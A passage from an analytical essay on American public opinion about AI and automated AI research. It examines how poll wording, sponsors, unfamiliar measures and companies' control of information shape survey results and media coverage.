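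Another possible cause is that the measures have no familiar unit. Most people know what it means for a town to lose 500 jobs, but not what a 19-point rise on a capabilities index means. Even to report the 26%, the Associated Press had to explain what Anthropic means by "leads". The lack of a familiar unit has been less of an obstacle since METR's assessment, because Scripps News and Marketplace could report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast. Nobody seems to have tested whether such wording helps. A researcher could give the 26% to one random group and "twice as fast" to another, then ask both groups a week later what they remembered.

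Companies also control most of the facts. They withhold evidence, as the redactions in METR's assessment show, and they influence when the press covers the subject. In September, the Associated Press explainer drew on announcements whose timing Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen. But reporters had enough material for clear headlines despite the redactions, so company control seems to better explain why the public can't check the story than why people might not have heard it.

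The polls themselves may play a part, because politicians and journalists often treat poll results as what the public thinks. Researchers have good evidence that wording changes the results. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 21% of likely voters chose a ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was required safety standards, but 63% did when the alternative was no regulation. A journalist could write an accurate headline from either figure. Fox News notes in its polls that the wording and order of questions can influence the results.

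Sponsors also choose the questions. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reports that 56% of voters had a favourable view of AI in a poll commissioned by the advocacy group Build American AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society. The two polls covered different groups in different months, so the sponsor can't explain the whole difference, but voters who had just considered AI's benefits would naturally sound more positive. Anthropic has also surveyed the public and found that Americans want accountability from the companies that build AI. The finding is more believable because it is awkward for an AI company to publish, but Anthropic still chose the questions.

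It is harder to show that leaving automated research out of polls keeps it out of politics. The influence may run mostly the other way, with pollsters adding questions after a subject becomes news. Quinnipiac presented its September questions about human survival as a response to recent warnings about rogue agents. If pollsters start asking about automated research in 2027, the reason will probably be coverage in autumn 2026.

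### Heard of it, but undecided

People can know about automated research without having a settled opinion on it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The rest, about a third, were unsure or didn't answer, which is a large share for a subject most people said they had followed.

An October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults also suggests that views are unsettled. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely to become too intellectually advanced for people to control. Since these shares total 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The two aren't strictly contradictory, but few people who had thought the matter through would expect both. Some respondents probably used "somewhat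 likely" to mean only that something was possible.

Opinions are firmer on broad principles. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. But support for a principle doesn't show which uses of AI people would accept. Someone who wants AI under human control might accept a research agent that a person supervises, or might object on learning that other AI models do most of the checking.

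The Argument's writers expect opinion to move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. They compare AI with abortion: before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, polls gave little warning of how voters would react. This is conjecture, and the incidents of summer 2026 offer little support for it so far. In February, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in October was 64%. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of three definite answers.

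Quinnipiac's results are easier to compare because it repeated its own question. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in the year to March 2026, to 55%. By the end of September, after the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown, the share was 53%. A question about daily life may not capture what people think of a break-in at a company they never deal with. All these polls came before METR's assessment and Anthropic's statement that it had met its own threshold, so they can't show whether that news changed anyone's mind.
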